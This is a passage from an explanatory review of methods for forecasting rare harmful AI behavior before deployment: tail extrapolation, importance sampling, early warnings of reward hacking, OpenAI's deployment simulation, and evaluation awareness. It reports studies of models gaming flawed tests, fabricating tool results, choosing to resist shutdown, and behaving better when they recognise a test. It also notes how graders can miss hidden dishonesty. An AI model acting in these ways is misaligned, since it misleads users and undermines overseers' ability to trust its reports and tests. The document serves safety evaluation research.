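### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. They aim to estimate Q(100,000) from a test of 1,000 queries.

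They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, which rises as p rises:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

By definition, one query in n scores above some value ψₙ, so S(ψₙ) = 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives the forecast:

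ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

They estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, then insert a larger n.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods, records and other extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends toward one of three types of distribution. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which

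S(x) = 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β)

Here μ and β set the distribution's location and spread. For very high x, ε is tiny and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε, so log S(x) is close to the straight line −(x − μ)/β. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution rather than one of the other two mainly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, so the straight-line fit should be checked for each model and set of queries.

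In an invented example, a test of 1,000 queries gives a line on which one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. From the first point to the second, −log p halves, which raises the score by log 2, or 0.69. If the line is straight, every further tenfold increase in n halves −log p again and raises the score by the same amount.

| One query in | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
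|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4 | −2.91 | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.3 | −0.83 | 10% |

The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will get a harmful answer about one time in ten, although the test would almost certainly have found no harmful answers if it had sampled only one answer per query. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to estimate how cold it is deeper down.

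### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, which simulated deployment. To save computing power, they mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling answers.

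Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that assumed a normal distribution of scores. Many of the probabilities were so small that a factor of 50 made little absolute difference, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

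They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n queries gets one answer. This is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i gets a harmful answer, and it can be high even if no single query is likely to produce harm. Forecasts from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

To test forecasts of misaligned actions, the researchers wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a shutdown. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of a misaligned choice was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Forecasts are most useful when no prompt in the test set has made the misaligned choice more likely than not. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively.

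A smaller experiment used sampled answers instead of the calculated probability of one sentence. In cases where the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast correctly put it above 50% in 75% of them. This figure is a sensitivity, so it doesn't show how often the method would predict a rise that doesn't happen.

Each forecast used only the test queries, as a prospective study would require. But the researchers had the larger sets too, so they could have adjusted the method after seeing how well it worked.

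### Kinds of query that the test set lacks

The forecasts depend on deployment queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by drawing both from one pool. They didn't test their method on real use, though Williams and colleagues later did so with a different method. In real use the distributions may differ, because users may find new uses for a model and attackers change their queries when the old ones fail.

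Even if the distribution stays the same, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous kind that makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. No forecast based on common prompts can succeed if the model's responses to them reveal little about its responses to the rare kind.

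They tried the method on toxic prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose that case to illustrate a large error, but the consistent underestimation is worrying. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were less often too low, possibly because they had generated all their queries about a substance in much the same way.

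To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model itself until its highest scores fall on the line. This reduced the squared error on held-out toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They warn that such training could also make the score a worse measure of safety, since a model might learn to put the harmful words later in its answer.

### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each query, and sampling thousands of answers to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's activations so that it refuses less often, sample answers from this altered version, and correct for the alteration:

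estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the chance that the original model would write it, and q(x) is the chance that the altered model would. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, while ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many for the same accuracy. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another estimator whose results could be used in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

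Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly affect the chance of a harmful answer. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, that chance was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for one of 25 rewordings.

They then split 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% of them to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides, and the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one.

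### Reward hacking that develops during training

A model can also become more dangerous during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. If the program has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, so researchers can measure a possible warning sign at one checkpoint and compare it with how often later checkpoints cheat.

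The number of training runs matters more here than the number of checkpoints. Checkpoints from one run share a history, like repeated blood tests on one patient, so 200 checkpoints from a few runs provide far less evidence than 200 independent cases.

The research group EleutherAI used importance sampling to look for reward hacking while it was still rare. It trained the open model GPT-OSS-20b on examples of cheating at coding problems and tested that model on other types of cheating. It also trained a second copy to cheat, took the opening words of that copy's reasoning, and had the main model continue from them. It then weighted each successful cheat by how likely the main model was to have written those opening words itself.

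| Checkpoint | Estimated cheats per million answers | Measured cheats per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 76 | 1,400,000 | 350,000 |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by a factor of roughly 600 to 100,000. At checkpoint 76, the estimated rate was above a million per million, or 100%, which is impossible. A developer who relied on the early estimates could have concluded that a training run was safe when the model was already cheating.

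EleutherAI found a likely explanation in the model's reasoning. The borrowed opening words were about deliberate cheating, but most early cheats seemed accidental, because they came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code the flawed tests accepted. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the cheats involved no words such as "exploit" or "bypass", compared with 17% at checkpoint 44.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the rise over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of cheating would later appear in more than 10% of answers. The AUROC was 0.90 at the earlier of two cutoffs and 1.00 at the later one. When EleutherAI took the opening words from an unrelated model instead, the AUROC was 0.63 and 0.82.

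But there were only 16 cases, 6 in which cheating passed 10% and 10 in which it didn't. Eight of those 10 came from models that had never trained on cheating. So 48 of the 60 pairs used to calculate the AUROC compare a model trained to cheat with one that wasn't, a difference a developer would know without a forecast. Wilhelm and colleagues' activation probe, which monitors a single response, had a similar weakness. EleutherAI itself considers the task too easy. It chose the 10% threshold without trying others, but it tried more complex prediction methods on the data and didn't test the trend on a new run. Because EleutherAI trained the model on examples of cheating, the study doesn't show whether the trend would predict cheating that a model discovers through reinforcement learning.

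### Asking the model about cheating solutions

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming tasks, rewarding it for passing tests with three known flaws. They used a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to check whether its solutions worked.

At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of cheating solutions. For each one, they asked the model whether the solution was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The warning sign was the share of solutions for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

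This share passed 35% near training step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as a hacking rate of at least 25% in two evaluations in a row, began about 40 steps later, near step 164. The sign also distinguished between checkpoints with similar current hacking rates. The table shows the average hacking rate 20 steps later for 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began.

| Warning sign | Current hacking below 5% | In between | Current hacking 15–30% |
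|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

A model that rarely cheated but had a high score was soon cheating more than one that cheated often but had a low score. This is promising, but the number of training steps might explain much of it. The score and the rate of cheating both rise during training, so among checkpoints with little cheating, those with a high score are probably the later ones. If most runs start cheating near step 164, counting steps might work just as well as the score. In Hathidara's household game, counting steps worked as well as an agent's stated confidence. Beigi and colleagues didn't compare the score with a step count.

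They call the 35% threshold "descriptive". The 40-step lead depends on that threshold, although the sign also came first at nearby thresholds. They average the main curves over several runs without saying how many, and they report no forecast for a new run.

Some reverse causation is also possible. In one of their examples, the model was already cheating at step 40 by using an object that counts as equal to anything, and it seemed to treat this as a correct solution. By step 140, it described the trick as not solving the task. The model may have learned to explain the cheat partly because training had already rewarded it for cheating. The sign would then be an early symptom of the hacking, but it could still help a developer stop the hacking from spreading.

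A version of the sign based on the model's activations appeared slightly earlier still. But the researchers found the activation patterns at step 200, after hacking had taken hold, and then looked for them in earlier checkpoints, so nobody could have used them as a warning during that run. To give a warning, the patterns would have to come from a previous run, and the study doesn't test whether patterns from one run work in another.

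Beigi and colleagues also changed the reward during training by switching to the complete tests at about step 180. The hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the warning sign stayed near 73%. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps. The sign therefore seems to measure how readily a model would cheat if cheating were rewarded. During those 80 steps, it would have wrongly suggested that the model was still hacking often, while correctly warning that hacking would resume if the flaw returned.

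### Predicting a training run before it starts

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict before training began when a model would reach the onset of hacking, which they define as the first step at which at least half of its attempts involve hacking. They collected 325 training runs that used 33 recipes, each made up of a starting model, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate. A model's hacking rate before training was a poor predictor of onset, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it.

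Their simulator stores, for each programming problem, the chance that the model will solve it, cheat or do neither. At each simulated step, it draws attempts at random according to these chances and then adjusts the chances for all the problems. It estimates the size of these adjustments from real runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of likely onset times.

The researchers fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the onset for 8 new recipes. They checked the predictions against 10 real runs of each recipe on a model with 4 billion parameters. The predicted median onset was off by 11% on average, and the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the recipes was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Predictions based on five real runs of the same recipe did worse, with an error of 24% and a correlation of 0.67, because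 onset varies so much from run to run.

They also tested the simulator's predictions on new runs, which gives stronger evidence than a good fit to old ones. They used the simulator to choose four problem orders that should delay hacking, and only then trained models with them. On average, hacking began 97% later than with four ordinary orders.

The new runs used the same pool of problems, and the researchers already knew the flaw and could detect its use automatically. The simulator can't predict a kind of cheating that its detector doesn't recognize. For a new set of tasks, a developer would first have to let small models learn to cheat on them to produce training examples for the simulator.

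## Forecasts made before a model's release

Researchers checked the forecasts of rare harmful answers and of reward hacking against more laboratory data, but a developer about to release a model needs to know how it will behave with real users. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested a method for predicting this, which they call deployment simulation, on ChatGPT. They take conversations that users had with the current model and have the new model write the next reply. If 20 in 100,000 of the new replies contain a certain kind of lie, they forecast that the same share of replies will contain it after release.

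### Regenerating the next reply

The method has five steps.

1. Sample past conversations. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
2. Regenerate the next reply. The new model answers the message in a setting that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
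3. Look for new misbehavior. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Freeze the estimates. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for a grader, which is a language model that labels each reply. The share of replies with each kind of misbehavior becomes the forecast.
5. Compare after release. The researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

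Suppose a user planning a trip with GPT-5.2 asked it, after three exchanges, to check a hotel's price. The simulation keeps the three exchanges and the request, deletes GPT-5.2's answer and has GPT-5.4 write its own. The grader then checks, for example, whether GPT-5.4 made up a price and claimed to have looked it up.

Williams and colleagues use much the same technique as Anthropic and AISI did when they re-ran incidents. The re-runs started just before a model had done something harmful, while Williams and colleagues start from randomly chosen messages, nearly all of which lead to harmless replies. This lets them estimate how often harmful replies occur overall, which was not possible from the re-runs.

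The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it misses cases where GPT-5.4's answers would have led the user to ask different questions. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

### The data and the two baselines

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 mainly served as a starting point, leaving three releases to forecast. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

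Eleven of the 20 tracked categories were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results or claiming to work on a task in the background. The measured rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler ones, which a forecast must beat to be useful. One assumes that each behavior will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI reports in its system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models). The tests use real user prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave, and they cover nine of the content categories.

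Prompts selected for past failures are good for checking whether a developer has fixed a known problem, but they don't measure how often the problem occurs in real use. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment prompts, while only 0.06% of its replies in real use contained harassment. It failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, yet in real use it gave forbidden help with this kind of crime in about 11 of every 100,000 replies.

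For each category, the researchers turned these results into rates by fitting a line that relates the three earlier models' test results to their rates in real use, with both on a logarithmic scale. With only three points, an error in one can shift the line substantially. The line for extremism was nearly useless because none of the three models had failed any prompt.

### Scoring a forecast rate

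The researchers registered three hypotheses. The main one was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates would. The other two were that it would also forecast them better than the Challenging Prompts would, and that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

For the first two hypotheses, they scored each forecast with the negative log-likelihood. If K of N real replies show a behavior and the forecast rate is p, then

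loss = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

The loss is low if the forecast gave the observed count a high probability. On average, a forecaster gets the lowest loss by stating the true rate. A forecast of exactly zero would get an infinite loss if the behavior occurred even once. To avoid this, the researchers estimate rates from counts as (K + ½) / (N + 1), which is always above zero.

This rule gives more weight to common behaviors. The table shows the extra loss over a perfect forecast for three behaviors, calculated from the published rates. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

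| Behavior | Measured rate | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | Extra loss, simulation | Extra loss, GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322 | 127 | 268 | 105 | 5 |
| Calculator hacking | 35 | 1.7 | 11 | 73 | 17 |
| Lying about tools | 207 | 198 | 65 | 0.2 | 98 |

The simulation underestimated the rate of fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 and the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. The error on fabricated facts still counted for more, because they were about nine times as common. The researchers mostly report results with a simpler measure that treats all behaviors alike and divides the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. A forecast of 10 when the real rate is 20 has an error of 2, as does a forecast of 20 when the real rate is 10.

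### Rising or falling

A developer may mainly want to know which kinds of misbehavior will become more common. The researchers compared the two methods on the nine content categories over three releases, for a total of 27 cases.

| Change in the real rate | Simulation right about direction | Challenging Prompts right about direction |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
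| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation did much better on the large changes, which matter most. It got 84% of them right when the researchers included the categories that the Challenging Prompts don't cover.

The comparison in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where both the old and the new model had failed none of the prompts, so the test predicted neither an increase nor a decrease. Without those three cases, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the Challenging Prompts got 7. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release with forecasts made before anyone had seen the outcomes. The simulation got all 4 right and the Challenging Prompts got 2.

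The first row also selects cases by what happened later, so it works like a sensitivity. Before a release, a developer sees only the predicted changes and needs to know how far to trust them, which is closer to a positive predictive value. In 12 of the 27 cases, the published simulated rates differ by a factor of at least 1.5 between the old and the new model. The predicted direction was right in 10 of those 12, and the real change was that large in 7. The predictions are still useful, but a developer who prepared for a large change in all 12 cases would have seen a smaller one in 5.

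### The main hypothesis fails

For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a lower loss than GPT-5.2's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, each category would be equally likely to favor either one. The researchers therefore flipped the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination, about a million in all. The simulation did at least as well as it actually had in 66% of these combinations (p = 0.66), so the result did not support the main hypothesis.

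Williams and colleagues offer two explanations. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes the old rates hard to beat as a forecast, and the simulation has a fixed bias that matters most where rates changed little. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, this split favors the simulation by construction, because a forecast of "no change" is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category of the first group and by less than that in every category of the second.

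Across all three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some behaviors are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's published rates had a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates.

The median errors lead to the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5 over all the forecasts. For GPT-5.4 alone, the median works out at about 1.5 whether the forecasts come from the simulation or from GPT-5.2's rates.

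Unlike the old rates, the simulation can detect a change. Lying about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation forecast the new rate to within 5%. But it was badly wrong about calculator hacking. It forecast a fall from GPT-5.2's 11 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, and the rate rose to 35.

The simulation had a lower loss than the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories and a lower average loss (p = 0.047). This supports the second hypothesis, but the researchers don't consider it confirmed, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

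The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behavior, as the third hypothesis predicted. That conclusion assumes the audit catches every behavior that appears at least 10 times in the sample. The only evidence of the audit's sensitivity comes from calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of that model's simulated replies would have found it before release. But the researchers already knew about the behavior when they ran the audit, and it was fairly common.

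All 20 categories come from a single release, so one flaw in the simulation can affect many of them. Testing forecasts on more releases would provide much stronger evidence than adding more categories.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers could separate these causes by simulating GPT-5.4 again, starting from users' conversations with GPT-5.4 instead of those with GPT-5.2.

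| Comparison | What differs | Error it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 simulated on its own conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | The setting | Unrealistic simulation |
| GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations, and on its own | The conversations | Change in use |
| GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | Both | The full forecast error |

The setting caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect setting, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, and they say they have since fixed this. This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software but can't control what users ask. However, the researchers made this diagnosis after seeing the errors, so only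 a forecast for a later release can show whether the fix works.

Rates also drift while a model is in use. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though the categories that varied most changed more between models. OpenAI sometimes updated the system prompt during a deployment, so the drift doesn't come only from users. The researchers had sampled GPT-5.2 conversations over about seven weeks, and they now think that using only the most recent ones would have worked better.

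### When the team fixed its forecasts

In 2026, the team registered its forecasts and hypotheses on the Open Science Framework, a public website where researchers can file a dated plan that they can't quietly change later.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 6 | The team registered its first forecasts, the hypotheses and the scoring rule |
| March 12–26 | Users had the conversations that the team later measured |
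| April 20 | The team registered new forecasts from a more realistic simulation |
| April 21 | The team first inspected the outcomes |
| Later | The team corrected two mistakes in its baselines |

The April update changed the forecasts but not the categories, the measurement period, the hypotheses or the scoring rule.

The reported dates are slightly inconsistent. The researchers planned to start measuring 7 days after release, which would put the release on March 5, but they say the March 6 filing came before the release. This doesn't affect the blinding, because the conversations they were trying to forecast hadn't yet taken place on either date.

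The corrections changed the results considerably. The table shows in how many categories the simulation had the lower loss at each stage.

| Forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20 | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

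One mistake was in the calculation of the rates from the Challenging Prompts. The other was a copying error, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Correcting the copying error reversed the main result, so that the simulation's average loss was higher than that of GPT-5.2's rates instead of lower. This shows how much the score depends on a few common behaviors. Both corrections made the simulation's results worse, so the team is unlikely to have made them to improve those results.

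Only the March 6 forecasts were fully prospective, and they don't clearly support either of the first two hypotheses. The April 20 forecasts were outcome-blinded and used only old conversations and the new model, both of which OpenAI had before the release. But the improved simulation didn't exist when OpenAI decided to release GPT-5.4, so its forecasts couldn't have informed that decision.

Outcome blinding is also a little weaker than forecasting before the outcomes occur. By April 20, people had been using GPT-5.4 for over six weeks, and team members could have formed an impression of its behavior from colleagues or users without opening the data. That impression probably wouldn't help them forecast a rate of 12 per 100,000, but it might suggest which parts of a simulation to improve.

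### Models that recognize a test

Deployment simulation also addresses a weakness of staged tests, where a model may recognize that it is, or might be, being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. If it makes the model behave better, forecasts based on the test will underestimate misbehavior.

Williams and colleagues tested how recognizable different transcripts were by showing complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of ordinary tests as tests. They also classified as tests 5.4% of the transcripts from real use and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of those from simulated conversations.

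The copies mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations they mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it while working, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's own reasoning. Mentions of being in an alignment test appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment-test samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about oversight more generally, such as what a grader might want, appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment-test samples and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones, as expected, since a simulated conversation is real except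 for its last reply.

Evaluation awareness may be a bigger problem in newer models than in GPT-5.2. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test.

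A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified tests 72% of the time and mentioned this in 11% of interactions. Someone who counted only these remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

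*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that none of these figures shows how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. Anthropic reviewed test transcripts with tools that read a model's internal state, and judged that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

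Researchers can measure how a model's beliefs about a test affect its behavior by changing only those beliefs. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line might also work partly as a hint to behave well.

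The results fit a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, in which the head of the testing organization Apollo Research reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behavior and adding awareness reduced it (Hobbhahn, 2025). If this holds generally, staged tests underestimate misbehavior, and by different amounts for different models. With the Fable models, a test that both recognized would show dishonesty rates of 7% for the newer model and 53% for the older one, while a test that neither recognized would show 34% and 57%. The older model's rate would be about eight times the newer model's in the first case and less than twice in the second.

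The bias can probably go the other way too, because some models may take more risks when they think that nothing is real.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Simulating a chat reply is fairly easy because the reply often depends on nothing outside the conversation. Agent runs are harder to simulate. An agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one run, and the results depend on the state of other systems at the time, which a developer usually can't recreate months later. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would be dangerous, since the model might cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

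Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the responses to the agent's commands. They tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used coding agents. To make the responses realistic, they gave this model the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. Where possible, it could run the agent's commands on the copy and return the real result.

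The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of endings to the same run, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated ending as real 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the same as guessing. The researchers had improved the prompts for both the simulating model and the judge over eight rounds, so the simulation may look less realistic on new kinds of work.

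When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own runs, the rates of misaligned behavior were close to those in real use. This tests the simulated setting but not a forecast for a new model. The researchers also forecast GPT-5.5's behavior as a coding agent, but they don't compare those forecasts with how it went on to behave. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

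Access to the original runs may also help less in the cases that matter most, where the new model acts very differently from the old one. If the new model probes a system its predecessor never touched, for example, the old run will contain few of the responses needed.

### Forecasts from public conversations

People outside OpenAI can't repeat the study because they don't have ChatGPT's conversations, but WildChat is a public substitute. In 2023 and 2024, its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published, and collected about a million conversations. The OpenAI team took 100,000 of them at random and had newer models rewrite the last reply in each.

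For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These tests were retrospective.

In the companion article *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) compared five OpenAI models in 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. They also ranked the models within each category, which removes the advantage of knowing that some behaviors are always common. The average correlation between the WildChat and real rankings was 0.57, so WildChat can reveal real differences between models. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking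 from GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although that behavior didn't exist when people wrote the prompts.

For the six categories most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, prediction errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories, probably because of a few extreme cases. WildChat contains little work by agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

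Graders rely on a model's reasoning to recognize dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't read it. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled in one category, concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 read replies to 10,000 prompts and judged whether each contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published comparison using Anthropic's Petri, a tool that stages long conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings of those 11 models were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). This may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about how a model behaves in dangerous situations. Sheahan and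 Carroll think it could also mean that both methods mostly measure common failings, such as poor instruction following. They had no real misbehavior rates for the other companies' models, and they acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models.

### Limits of a simulated deployment

The method can reveal only the misbehavior that its grader detects. Because the same grader labels the simulated and the real replies, many of its mistakes cancel out in the comparison. If it missed half of all lies in both, the forecasts could look perfect while the true rate was twice as high. The problem would get worse if future models hid their intentions or left important steps out of their reasoning. The measured rate of dishonesty might then fall in both simulation and real use, and the comparison after release would appear to confirm a forecast that was too low.

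The forecasts also assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. A new feature, a news event or the start of a school year can change what people ask. Williams and colleagues studied a series of similar models, and they warn that their results aren't evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, if a company gives its next model access to users' bank accounts for the first time, earlier conversations won't show how the model will use that access.

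The main study left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everything that other companies' software sends to OpenAI's models, so its rates may not apply to those uses.

OpenAI estimates that these forecasts also cannot cover behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Developers could search for rarer cases with prompts designed to provoke them, or extrapolate from the riskiest queries, as Jones and colleagues did.

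Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to check. OpenAI has used results from simulated deployments to decide on fixes and releases. If a simulation shows a high rate of some behavior and the company retrains the model before releasing it, nobody will learn whether the original forecast was right. Studies that predict blood clots have the same problem when patients take blood thinners. An AI company can reduce the problem by running the simulation again on the version it releases and registering those forecasts too.

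## Choosing and running a prospective test

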